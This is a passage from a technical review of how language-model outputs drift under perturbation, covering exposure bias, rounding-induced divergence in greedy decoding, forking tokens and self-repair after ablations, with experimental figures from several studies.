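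Foster and colleagues then show that models trained in the usual way can avoid the amplification without such practice. Language models minimise the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that they give to the true token. Summed over a text, this is the log loss of the whole text, so training fits the distribution over whole texts. Suppose that there are $|\Pi|$ candidate models, that one of them is the true distribution $p^*$, and that training picks the candidate $\hat p$ with the lowest loss on $n$ texts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

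$$D_H^2(\hat p,p^*)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\hat p(y)}-\sqrt{p^*(y)}\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The right-hand side of the bound does not include the length of the texts. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the quality of generated text is scored between 0 and 1, the trained model's average score is at most $D_H$ below that of the true distribution. With a million candidates and 10,000 training texts, the shortfall is at most 0.06 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the texts have a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

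The reason is easiest to see when the expert always makes the same choice at a given prefix. The model and the expert then write the same text until the model first departs from the expert. The probability that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whichever of them writes, and training on the expert's text can control it. The proof counts the largest possible loss once for each text that departs, so it doesn't depend on what the model does afterward.

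Errors can still do harm, and the theorem offers no way to repair them. But longer training texts contain more tokens to learn from, and under the theorem's conditions the error per token falls fast enough to offset the greater length. One condition is that the set of candidates doesn't become richer as texts get longer, which is plausible for a network that uses the same weights at every position. This condition may not have held in one experiment by Foster and colleagues, who trained small transformers to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. The trained copies fell further behind the expert as the sequences got longer, and by the researchers' estimate, an expert for longer sequences was also a more complex network. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where length did not make the task harder, the shortfall did not grow.

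The other condition is that the candidates include the true distribution, which is implausible for any network trained on internet text. Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens when they don't. If the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of $\eta$ from the true distribution, training with log loss on texts of $T$ tokens can pick a model whose squared distance is of the order of $\eta T$. For example, with a best candidate at 0.0001 and texts of 1,000 tokens, the trained model's squared distance can be near 0.1. They prove that growth of this order can occur with every objective that adds up a loss token by token. A different statistical method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. They also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, even for a simple class of models.

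Theory thus allows anything from no amplification to a great deal, depending on how well the network can represent its training text. Finding out how far actual models drift requires experiments.

### Three experiments on older models

The simplest test is to score the same model with and without teacher forcing. Wu and colleagues did this in 2018 with translation models, splitting each translated sentence into halves and scoring each half by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Researchers already knew that the second half usually scores lower, and many blamed the build-up of errors. When Wu and colleagues fed the model the true preceding words instead of its own, the first half of English-to-Chinese translations gained 1.70 points and the second half gained 2.64. The later words also gained more in the other language pairs, as expected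 if errors build up.

Even with teacher forcing, the second half still scored lower than the first. When models wrote their translations from right to left, the left half again scored higher, although they wrote it last. In translations into Japanese, the right half scored higher whichever direction the model wrote in. Wu and colleagues conclude that error propagation is real but overstated, and that sentence structure accounts for more of the gap. Their figures for the gain from teacher forcing may themselves overstate exposure bias, because a model that is given the reference as it translates follows the reference's wording more closely. This raises BLEU even where the model's own wording was equally good.

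He and colleagues looked for drift in longer, freer text. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more from either the real article or the model's own continuation. They then scored the next 20 tokens the model wrote. If errors accumulate, scores should be lower after the model's own prefixes, and the gap should widen as the prefixes get longer. Real prefixes improved the scores by about 1 per cent or less on every automatic measure, and the gain did not grow in a way that would suggest accumulation, even with prefixes of 80 or 100 tokens. Human raters found the text about 1 per cent better after real prefixes and about 3 per cent more consistent with what came before, again without a clear trend.

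The test did respond to worse prefixes. Replacing 30 per cent of the tokens in a real prefix with random ones lowered BLEU by about 10 per cent. Shuffling the prefix's words lowered it by 5.9 per cent at 20 tokens and 10.2 per cent at 60, so the drop from shuffling did grow with length. He and colleagues then let the model continue from a shuffled prefix and scored only the later text. The drop shrank as the model wrote more text before the scored part. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps ordinary errors from building up.

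The model recovered fluent Wikipedia prose in this experiment. BLEU here compares the output with Wikipedia text in general, not with the rest of the same article, so a model could score well after changing the subject. He and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that ignores its context altogether would pass their test. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a steady slide into nonsense, but it does not show that a text returns to its earlier course.

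Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the regret from the imitation-learning bound. They measured the error at each token as the KL divergence from an "oracle", which stands in for the true distribution, to the model under test. Averaging this over human prefixes gives $\varepsilon$, and adding it up over the model's own prefixes gives the regret. The share of error that they attribute to exposure bias, over a text of length $l$, is

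$$\frac{R_{\le l}-l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}\times 100$$

They gave GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and let it continue to a length of up to 512. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which means that the total error grew faster than the text. It also depended strongly on how they chose each token:

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
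|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five likeliest partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the model's own probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as nearly quadratic, but the total is far below the worst case. It is 61 per cent larger than it would be without accumulation, whereas the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ would allow it to be several hundred times as large at this length. The bound doesn't strictly apply to their measure, because it assumes an error of at most 1 per token and KL divergence has no upper limit.

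Perplexity, the usual score for language models, does not measure this drift. It is a teacher-forced measurement, the exponential of the average log loss on held-out human text. Across text lengths, its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on human prefixes, but only at 0.40 with the regret per token. All four rows of the table come from the same model with the same perplexity, yet the excess error ranges from 25 to 70 per cent.

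### Why the two results differ

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. He et al. also ran a version of their experiment that compares next-token distributions, as Arora et al. do. Both experiments give the ratio of the error on the model's own prefixes to the error on prefixes from the data, so the figures can be compared.

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | Small transformer with 4 layers | GPT-2, 117 million parameters |
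| Stand-in for the truth | The larger model that wrote the training text | GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia |
| Length of the model's own text | 20 to 60 tokens | Up to about 460 tokens |
| Measure of error | Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, both bounded | KL divergence, unbounded |
| Excess error under plain sampling | 0.1 to 2.7% | 39% |

Length probably explains part of the difference, since an excess that grows in proportion to length would be much smaller after 60 tokens. The measure of error also matters, because a few prefixes where the model gives almost no probability to a token to which the oracle gives substantial probability can dominate an average KL divergence, but not the average of a bounded measure.

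The oracle is the weakest part of the larger figure. In the experiment of He and colleagues, the stand-in is the source of the training data, so its predictions are correct at every prefix. The oracle of Arora and colleagues is a language model that learned from human text. When GPT-2 has repeated the same sentence five times, that text is also unlike the training data of the fine-tuned copy that serves as the oracle, so the divergence between them may reflect the copy's errors as much as GPT-2's. Greedy decoding and beam search make this problem worse because they lead to prefixes that people and sampling would rarely produce.

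The evidence supports a small degradation over short stretches of sampled text. A degradation over longer stretches is plausible but poorly measured, and the decoding method makes a large difference. The results are also old. GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the largest models in the 2026 study below, and none of the three experiments involved models trained to follow instructions or to check their own reasoning.

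### Errors that are there from the first token

Some failures of generated text have causes other than drift. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that critics of next-token prediction confuse two problems. The first is that a model can predict well from correct prefixes but make errors that compound when it continues its own text. The second is that teacher-forced training can fail to produce a good next-token predictor at all. They support the distinction with an experiment that isolates the second problem.

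The task is to find a route through a graph in which several paths of equal length lead outward from a central node. The model reads the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the far end of one path, and must write the nodes from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires working out which path ends at the goal. After that, each node has exactly one link leading outward. During teacher-forced training the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so it can learn to look up the next link without planning a route. Once it has learned this shortcut, it can learn about planning only from predicting the first node, which provides too little information for it to learn to plan.

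Transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, all fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, they found the right route about once in $d$ attempts, no better than choosing a path at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node, the models almost always followed that path to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. Models trained to write the route backwards from the goal, where every step is a simple lookup, did much better, and even small ones trained from scratch could solve the task. The models could therefore represent a solution.

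A teacher-forced average would hide most of this failure. On a graph with five paths of four nodes each, the model gets the first node right 20 per cent of the time and the other three nearly always, so its average accuracy is 80 per cent per node. From that average, the constant-error formula would give $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent of routes correct. The actual figure is about 20 per cent, because the errors are concentrated in the first node, which decides the route. Yet errors do not compound in the generated text, since the model makes its only real mistake at the first node and then follows the wrong path without further error.

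### How a model's own answers influence the next ones

Whether errors build up depends on how much a model's earlier output changes its later output, and in which direction. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. He wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and paired the questions about each subject in both orders. For each of the 3,600 pairs, he inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question and measured the log-odds of "Yes" on the second. The two conversations differ only in that one token, so it causes the whole difference in log-odds.

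In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" on the second by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, it moved the probability by 71 points. The effect was still present in the two largest models, at 6 and 12 points. The direction of the effect varied far more than its size. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in every pair for Qwen3-0.6B, but in only 12 per cent of pairs for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Changing the latter model's system prompt to describe it as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent raised that share to 81 per cent.

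A negative influence may extend the first answer instead of correcting it. For example, a model that has called chess a sport may become less ready to call it mainly a hobby. The results rule out a constant tendency of language models either to compound what they have written or to resist it, because even the wording of the system prompt can reverse the direction of the influence. They don't show how often drift happens in practice, because Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models generate them. His measurement therefore uses fixed prefixes, including answers that a model would rarely have given.

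### From trained models to patched ones

All the evidence on exposure bias concerns models that were not altered after training. The result of Foster and colleagues applies to a model that fits its training text better than any other candidate. A patched or steered model does not meet that condition, because it was never trained in its altered state or on the prefixes that the intervention leads it to write. Evidence that the original model handles its own text well therefore does not show how well the altered model handles its own.

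How long an intervention lasts matters for recovery. After a patch at a single position, once the cached keys and values it changed no longer have an influence, the original network is reading a text with a few unusual words in it. That resembles the damaged prefixes of He and colleagues, and a return to normal prose is plausible. With steering at every token, or an edit to the weights, the network that would have to repair the text is itself altered. A steering vector also pushes each new token in the same direction, adding to a text that already leans that way, whereas shuffled words don't push the text in any particular direction. A later section covers recovery from steering.

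Interventions are easier to study than exposure bias in one respect. Arora and colleagues needed an oracle because nobody knows the true distribution of human text. A researcher measuring how an intervention's effect changes along the altered model's own text can use the original model as the reference and compute its exact probabilities at any prefix. In the refusal example of the previous section, the summed KL divergence from the original model to the steered one is 62 per cent higher on the steered model's prefixes than on the original model's. The steering vector alone causes this excess, since the original model has no error relative to itself.

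Armstrong's study also suggests that a small change in perplexity doesn't mean an intervention has left a model intact. He found that a single direction in the residual stream carries most of the influence of one answer on the next. He ablated this direction in the 19 models trained to follow instructions, leaving the first token of the text untouched. In Qwen3-1.7B, this raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.3 per cent, but 40 per cent of the model's answers switched between yes and no when he asked it single questions with no earlier answer in the conversation.

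## How does one changed token lead to a different text?

When a patched or steered model writes a different text from the original model, part of the difference may have little to do with what the intervention did inside the network. Almost any disturbance, however small, can cause greedy decoding to produce a different text. Rounding errors give an idea of how large that part can be. They regularly change what a model writes, even though the weights, prompt and decoding rule stay the same and the errors don't push the model toward any particular behaviour.

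### Rounding as the smallest perturbation

BF16, a 16-bit number format in which many language models run, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Just above 1, the numbers it can represent are 0.0078 apart, and sums are rounded to the nearest one, so the order of additions can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

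GPUs split long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the number of prompts in a batch, the padding around each prompt and the number of GPUs. These settings change the last digits of the logits, although in exact arithmetic they would not affect the output of greedy decoding.

### One flip in numbers

Yuan and colleagues print the likeliest next tokens at the point where two BF16 runs on the same question part ways:

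| Token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |

The margin is ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. The ratios among "have", "need" and "'m" are almost the same in both runs, so only the logit of "know" moved, by 0.125 relative to the rest. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. The figures are therefore consistent with one rounding step in a single logit, after which one run produces "know" and the other "have".

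Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the general condition. Let $a$ be the original first choice, $z$ the original logits and $\Delta z$ the change in them. Ties aside, greedy decoding picks a different token exactly when some token $b$ satisfies

$$\Delta z_b-\Delta z_a \;>\; z_a-z_b$$

The condition is simple algebra, and it holds for a patch or a steering vector as well as for rounding. An intervention can flip the choice only by changing the difference between two logits. Raising every logit by 3 flips nothing, but lowering only the top token's logit by 0.2 flips the choice wherever that token leads by less than 0.2.

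Until the condition holds somewhere, the two runs produce the same tokens from the same prefix. The first position where it holds is the first divergence. From the next token on, the runs have different prefixes, so the differences between their predictions depend on how the model continues "know" and how it continues "have", and no longer on the size of the original disturbance. Those differences can be much larger than a rounding step, so they flip more tokens, and the texts move apart in a divergence cascade.

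Under greedy decoding, a fixed-prefix run can show exactly where free-running output would first diverge. A researcher can run the altered model along the text that the original model generated and find the first position where its top choice differs from that text. In a free run, the altered model would diverge at the same position, provided that the intervention and the numerical settings are the same in both runs. Later disagreements along the fixed text don't show where free-running output would differ, because the altered model would by then have a different prefix.

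### How soon the texts diverge

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in BF16 on arithmetic problems from GSM8K and science questions from ARC, with up to 128 new tokens per prompt. Their reference run computed one token per pass, and they compared it with three procedures that should give identical text. One was speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens and the model checks them all in one pass.

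| Procedure | Texts that differ from the reference | Median first divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run repeated | 0 of 60 | none |
| Four guessed tokens checked per pass | 90 of 150 | token 62 |
| Prompt padded to a multiple of 64 tokens | 102 of 150 | token 34 |
| Four prompts in one batch | 104 of 150 | token 44 |

With four-token checking, 32 per cent of the texts had diverged by token 64 and 60 per cent by token 128. The hazard is the chance that a text that has matched so far diverges at the next token. These shares imply a hazard of about 6 per 1,000 tokens over the first 64 tokens and 8 per 1,000 over the next 64. The share of matching texts fell steadily, so a divergence rate means little unless the length of the text is also given.

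All 296 first divergences across the three procedures occurred where the reference run had a margin of 0.375 or less, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions, and 39 per cent of them occurred at an exact tie. A small margin is necessary for a rounding flip but far from sufficient. The rounding error also has to shift the scores toward the competing token, and only a fraction of the 8 per cent of positions with a margin of 0.25 or less flipped. A stronger intervention can change many more tokens, since more than a third of positions had a margin below 2.

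Khan and Kumar R also changed the weights by simulating storage with fewer bits, and compared the model's top choices before and after the change along the reference text. The top choice agreed at 98.4 per cent of positions with 8-bit weights and at 80.9 per cent with 4-bit weights. If the disagreements were evenly spaced, the first would come after about 60 tokens with 8-bit weights and after about five with 4-bit weights. Even an edit as mild as the 8-bit one would then change most texts of a few hundred words.

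Flips are spread unevenly across texts, however. On 60 prompts from two other benchmarks, Khan and Kumar R found 147 flips along the reference texts, an average of 2.45 per text. If the flips had been scattered at random, about 9 per cent of the texts would have had none. In free generation on the same prompts, 20 per cent of the texts stayed identical, probably because flips cluster in texts with many near ties.

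Du and colleagues compared number formats on more models. They ran greedy decoding in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision, and generated up to 256 tokens. They report that 49 to 100 per cent of prompts gave different texts, across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks of mathematics and code. The rates of 100 per cent come from Qwen models with what they call BF16 saturation. One of these models diverged at the first token on every prompt, which looks more like a failure in one format than the effect of a small disturbance. Four models that are neither saturated nor at the low end of the range had rates of 59 to 82 per cent. When Du and colleagues used FP32, the 32-bit format, for both runs, all texts matched.

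In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the numerical error in the hidden states was about the same size in texts that diverged as in texts that didn't. The average margin was 0.04 at the first divergence and 5.7 at comparison positions in the texts that agreed. The difference in margins is partly due to the design, since rounding is very unlikely to cause a first divergence at a large margin. The similar error sizes are more informative, because they suggest that a token flips when the text produces a near tie, not when the error is unusually large.

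A text classifier lacks this amplification because it makes only one decision per input. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied how the computer executed them. Changes that affected only the arithmetic altered a label only where the two leading classes were nearly tied. Switching from full precision to BF16 changed about 1 per cent of the labels from the fully generative GPT-2 classifiers and none from the standard BERT classifiers. A generated text contains hundreds of decisions, and changing any of them changes the input to all the later ones.

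### What the cache carries before the first flip

Rounding error remains in the cache even while the words still match. Khan and Kumar R separated the error from the current pass from the error in the keys and values that earlier passes had stored in the cache. Along the reference text, an altered pass that read the reference cache flipped 7.6 of every 1,000 top choices. A reference-style pass that read an altered cache flipped 8.0. Both changes together flipped 7.0, so the two effects are not additive. A top choice flips when the total error reverses a near tie, and two errors can cancel.

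They then used an oracle during free generation. Wherever the four-token check would have picked a different token from the reference, the model recomputed that position one token at a time but still read the existing cache. Of 100 texts, 49 still diverged, compared with 61 without the oracle. Rebuilding the whole generated part of the cache at the positions with small margins removed every divergence but took about seven passes per token. Rebuilding only the last 16 entries left 32 per cent of texts different. Old cache entries thus have some influence on later choices, which also matters for a patch that acts only once.

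### Small differences, then a jump

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, examined a similar process in the hidden states. They added a small random vector to a prompt's embeddings, which are the vectors that represent its tokens at the network's input. They then let the model generate and tracked the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Nearby runs separated in intermittent jumps, while the states stayed within a bounded region. Jaca and colleagues read this as a sign of chaos and propose that attention drives it.

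Token selection alone would produce such jumps in the separation between two runs. As long as both runs choose the same token, they receive the same input embedding, and only the cache carries the disturbance forward. When they first choose different tokens, their inputs differ by the distance between the two token embeddings, which does not depend on the size of the original disturbance. The separation can still look smooth when averaged over many prompts, because different texts jump at different positions.

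Chaos theory measures sensitivity by the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the rate at which two nearby trajectories separate:

$$\|\delta(t)\|\approx\|\delta(0)\|\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta(0)$ is the initial difference and $\delta(t)$ is the difference after $t$ steps. The definition assumes that the initial difference can be arbitrarily small. In greedy generation of a fixed length, a small enough disturbance changes no tokens unless there is an exact tie, so the difference between the texts is zero. A slightly larger disturbance changes one token, and the difference jumps to a size that does not depend on $\delta(0)$, so no single rate describes both cases. A researcher could hold the tokens fixed and measure how the hidden states separate before any token changes, but that would be a teacher-forced measurement and would leave out the jump.

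The growing context is a further difficulty. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a text generator's state is its whole context, which gains a dimension with every token and can never return to an earlier value. Claims about loops and attractors are therefore claims about the most recent tokens. It is also unclear what to compare after two texts diverge, since token 80 of one may belong to a different sentence from token 80 of the other. Jaca and colleagues address this by adding distance measures that align two trajectories before comparing them.

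Halving the size of the disturbance roughly doubles the average number of tokens before the first flip, because it roughly halves the number of near ties that the disturbance can flip. (This assumes that margins near zero are spread evenly.) In a chaotic system, where differences grow exponentially, halving the initial difference only delays the separation by a fixed number of steps, $\ln 2/\lambda$. FP32 has 16 more binary digits of precision than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If the first divergence comes after about 100 tokens in BF16, it should come after several million in FP32. If differences instead grew by 1 per cent per token, the smaller errors would delay divergence by only about 1,100 tokens.

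The results of Yuan and colleagues fit the longer wait. They ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Two reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, their answer lengths in BF16 had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across the 12 runs, averaged over problems. In FP32 the standard deviation was zero, which suggests that the texts were identical. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation in FP32 was still about 140 tokens, as one would expect if flips become very rare but not impossible.

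### A loop without discrete tokens

The difficulty with the Lyapunov exponent disappears if the model never commits to a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop that feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the previous one, so the context does not grow. With $x$ as the vector fed back, $E$ as the matrix of token embeddings and $T$ as the sampling temperature, one step is

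$$F(x)=E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big)$$

This function is smooth, so a small change in $x$ produces a proportional change in the next step, and the exponent has its usual meaning. Jones found that changing the temperature or the strength of a steering vector moved the loop between repeating cycles and chaos, and he estimated positive exponents over finite runs. In the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, changing only how the computer grouped the requests altered the leading tokens of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

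Jones ran these loops in 64-bit arithmetic, whose rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller than those of FP32. Continuous feedback can amplify even errors this small, because it passes every difference on to the next step. When the model instead chooses a token, differences too small to change the choice do not reach the new input. Jones notes that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system, so his exponents do not transfer to it.

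### Different wording and different outcomes

Two texts can diverge early and still reach the same result. On the ARC questions, four-token checking changed 60 of 77 texts. In 52 of these pairs both texts named an option that Khan and Kumar R could extract, and it was the same option every time. Across all the procedures that changed texts, the option differed in 2 of 192 such pairs. Du and colleagues found more varied results when they compared BF16 with FP16:

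| Model and benchmark | Different text | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 74% | 2.4% (program passes or fails its tests) |
| TinyLlama, GSM8K | 59% | 42% (final number) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 82% | 19% (answer right or wrong) |

The outcomes in the table differ in strictness, since a change from one wrong number to another counts in the second row but not in the third. Even so, outcomes seem to change most where the model has no firm answer. TinyLlama solved about 2 per cent of the GSM8K problems in a related test, so most of its final numbers were wrong to begin with. Qwen2.5-3B solved just over a quarter. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 per cent with its usual chat format, changed between right and wrong on only 2 per cent.

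An aggregate score can hide such changes. Of the 19 answers in 100 that changed between right and wrong for Qwen2.5-3B, 9 were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so its accuracy was almost the same in both formats, at 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16. Changes tend to cancel out less on a small benchmark with long answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues tested, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9 percentage points across the 12 BF16 configurations on AIME 2024, but of only 1 point on MATH500.

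### The few tokens that decide

Only some tokens affect the outcome when a rounding flip changes them. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such tokens directly. They took one answer from GPT-3.5 and listed the other tokens the model might plausibly have written at each position. They then sampled a batch of continuations from each alternative and recorded the final answers. The resulting distribution of outcomes for a token plays the same role as the token's value in the telescoping identity of the second section. A forking token is one whose replacement leads to a very different distribution.

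In one question about an actress, the right answer stayed the most likely until token 34, when most of the probability suddenly shifted to a wrong name. Some forks are easy to understand. A model that writes "The current year is 2021" will name a different British head of state from one that writes 2024. Other forks occurred at spaces or punctuation marks. Bigelow and colleagues found examples in every kind of task they studied, but they used GPT-3.5, an old model, so their results don't show how often forks occur in current ones.

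A forking token is not necessarily a near tie. Rounding easily flips a near tie between synonyms, but the flip rarely matters. At a fork, the model may have a clear preference that rounding cannot overturn. *Sparse but Critical*, which swapped tokens between a base model and its trained version (see the second section), reports that one of its two training methods changed predictions mostly where the base model was uncertain, while the other also overrode confident predictions. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response, and both methods mostly moved probability among tokens that were already among the base model's candidates. An intervention can likewise reverse a few confident choices that rounding would not change.

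The clearest test of changing a single token comes from *TISD* (2026), which studies how a model (the "student") can learn from a copy of itself (the "teacher") that has extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or an error message. The experimenters collected failed programming attempts by three Qwen3 models. In each attempt, they found the token where the teacher's prediction differed most from the student's and inserted the teacher's most probable token there.

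Changing only that token in the program repaired at most 1.7 per cent of the failures. The experimenters then deleted everything after the token and had a model rewrite the rest. As a control, they kept the student's original token and let the student rewrite what followed.

| Share of failed attempts that then succeeded | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token, student rewrites the rest | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
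| Teacher's token, student rewrites the rest | 1.5% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Teacher's token, teacher rewrites the rest | 7.9% | 10.5% | 13.3% |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one token raised the success rate from 1.7 to 9.9 per cent, and nearly all of the gain came through the text that the student wrote after it. The control also had a second attempt, so that alone can't explain the rise. But the counts are small. The 13.3 per cent in the last row corresponds to 24 successes, which implies about 180 failed attempts, so the comparison is between roughly 3 successes and 18. The two smaller models gained little or nothing, so the benefit of a good token depends on the model's ability to use it.

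In the 4B and 8B models, more than 70 per cent of the chosen tokens lay outside the working code, in comments or the surrounding reasoning. They were not obvious errors that someone reading the program would correct. The student also disagreed more with the teacher on the new text that followed the replacement. In the 8B model, the average KL divergence per token was 2.37 times as high on the rewritten text as on the original. This difference arose with the same student and teacher, and a score on the original text would have missed it.

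### What a pair of greedy outputs can show

Researchers often illustrate an intervention with two greedy outputs, one from before it and one from after. Up to the first divergence, the pair is equivalent to a teacher-forced comparison of top choices. It shows that the intervention left every choice in the shared part unchanged and reversed the next one. Reversing a margin of 5 at that token takes a substantial shift, whereas rounding alone could reverse a margin of 0.1. After that, the altered model continues from its own new token, and the pair alone can't separate the influence of that token from the continuing influence of the intervention.

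An intervention can have an effect even when the outputs are identical, because greedy decoding picks the same token unless the shift exceeds the margin between the top two logits. At a typical position in Khan and Kumar R's tests, a shift of up to about 3 logits would have left the output unchanged.

Different outputs are weak evidence that the intervention did what the researcher intended, since changing the batch size would also alter most texts of a few hundred tokens in many BF16 models. If the original model ran alone and the altered one ran in a batch, rounding might explain the whole difference. Running both under the same numerical settings removes this problem. But an intervention unrelated to the behaviour under study can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that choice may change the direction of the rest of the text.

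A set of prompts with a defined outcome is more informative, provided that the researcher looks at the direction of the changes. The 19 changed answers of Qwen2.5-3B split 9 to 10 between the two directions, although the count alone would suggest a strong effect. By chance, 19 changes would split 15 to 4 or more unevenly only about 2 per cent of the time.

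## When does a model correct itself after a perturbation?

A language model can offset a perturbation at two stages. Within a single forward pass, later layers can make up for an attention head that a researcher has ablated. Over many tokens, the model can read the text it has generated, write "Wait, that's not right" and start again. A fixed-prefix score includes compensation within the pass, because the researcher reads the logits after the last layer, but it can't include a restart, because the fixed text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

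### Compensation within one forward pass

When later components compensate for a perturbation, researchers call it self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described it in the model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study GPT-2 small on the task from the first section, in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names. The intact model gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowers the logit difference only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backup heads and the name movers together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

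Gong and colleagues tested whether this extra contribution maintains the prediction by ablating the name movers while fixing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

The small drop of 0.28 is the right figure for predicting how the ablated model completes the sentence, because the same self-repair takes place in free-running generation. It understates how much the name movers normally contribute, because it measures only the effect that remains after self-repair.

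Backups are hard to find in the intact model, where ablating one of them alone may change very little. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$, here the name movers. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{score}_u=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z$ is the change in the logits that ablating $u$ causes in each condition, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of that change. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best score computed from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. The backups thus respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any damage of that size.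 The method has weaker support elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score agreed in direction with independently measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Self-repair also has more than one source. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits it into parts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. When ten heads were ablated, the other components restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from heads and MLPs that began to contribute more to the answer. The rest is the combined effect of a rescaling step before the output and copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a token the model is about to repeat. Edits to the weights can also trigger self-repair. It appeared when the heads' weights were stored with only 4 bits per weight, which leaves the heads active but less accurate.

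### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components which seem to compensate for an ablation already counteract the ablated component's signal in the intact model. Once that signal is gone, they have less to counteract, and the prediction partly recovers without any component switching on. The paper therefore disputes the implication of the word "repair" that some components respond to damage.

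They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements that were either true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues set them to a series of values on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the neuron has its normal value, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has the value it takes on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. Zero is the midpoint, where the neuron carries no information about the verdict. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict at each value. Within this range, the results lay close to a straight line:

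$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

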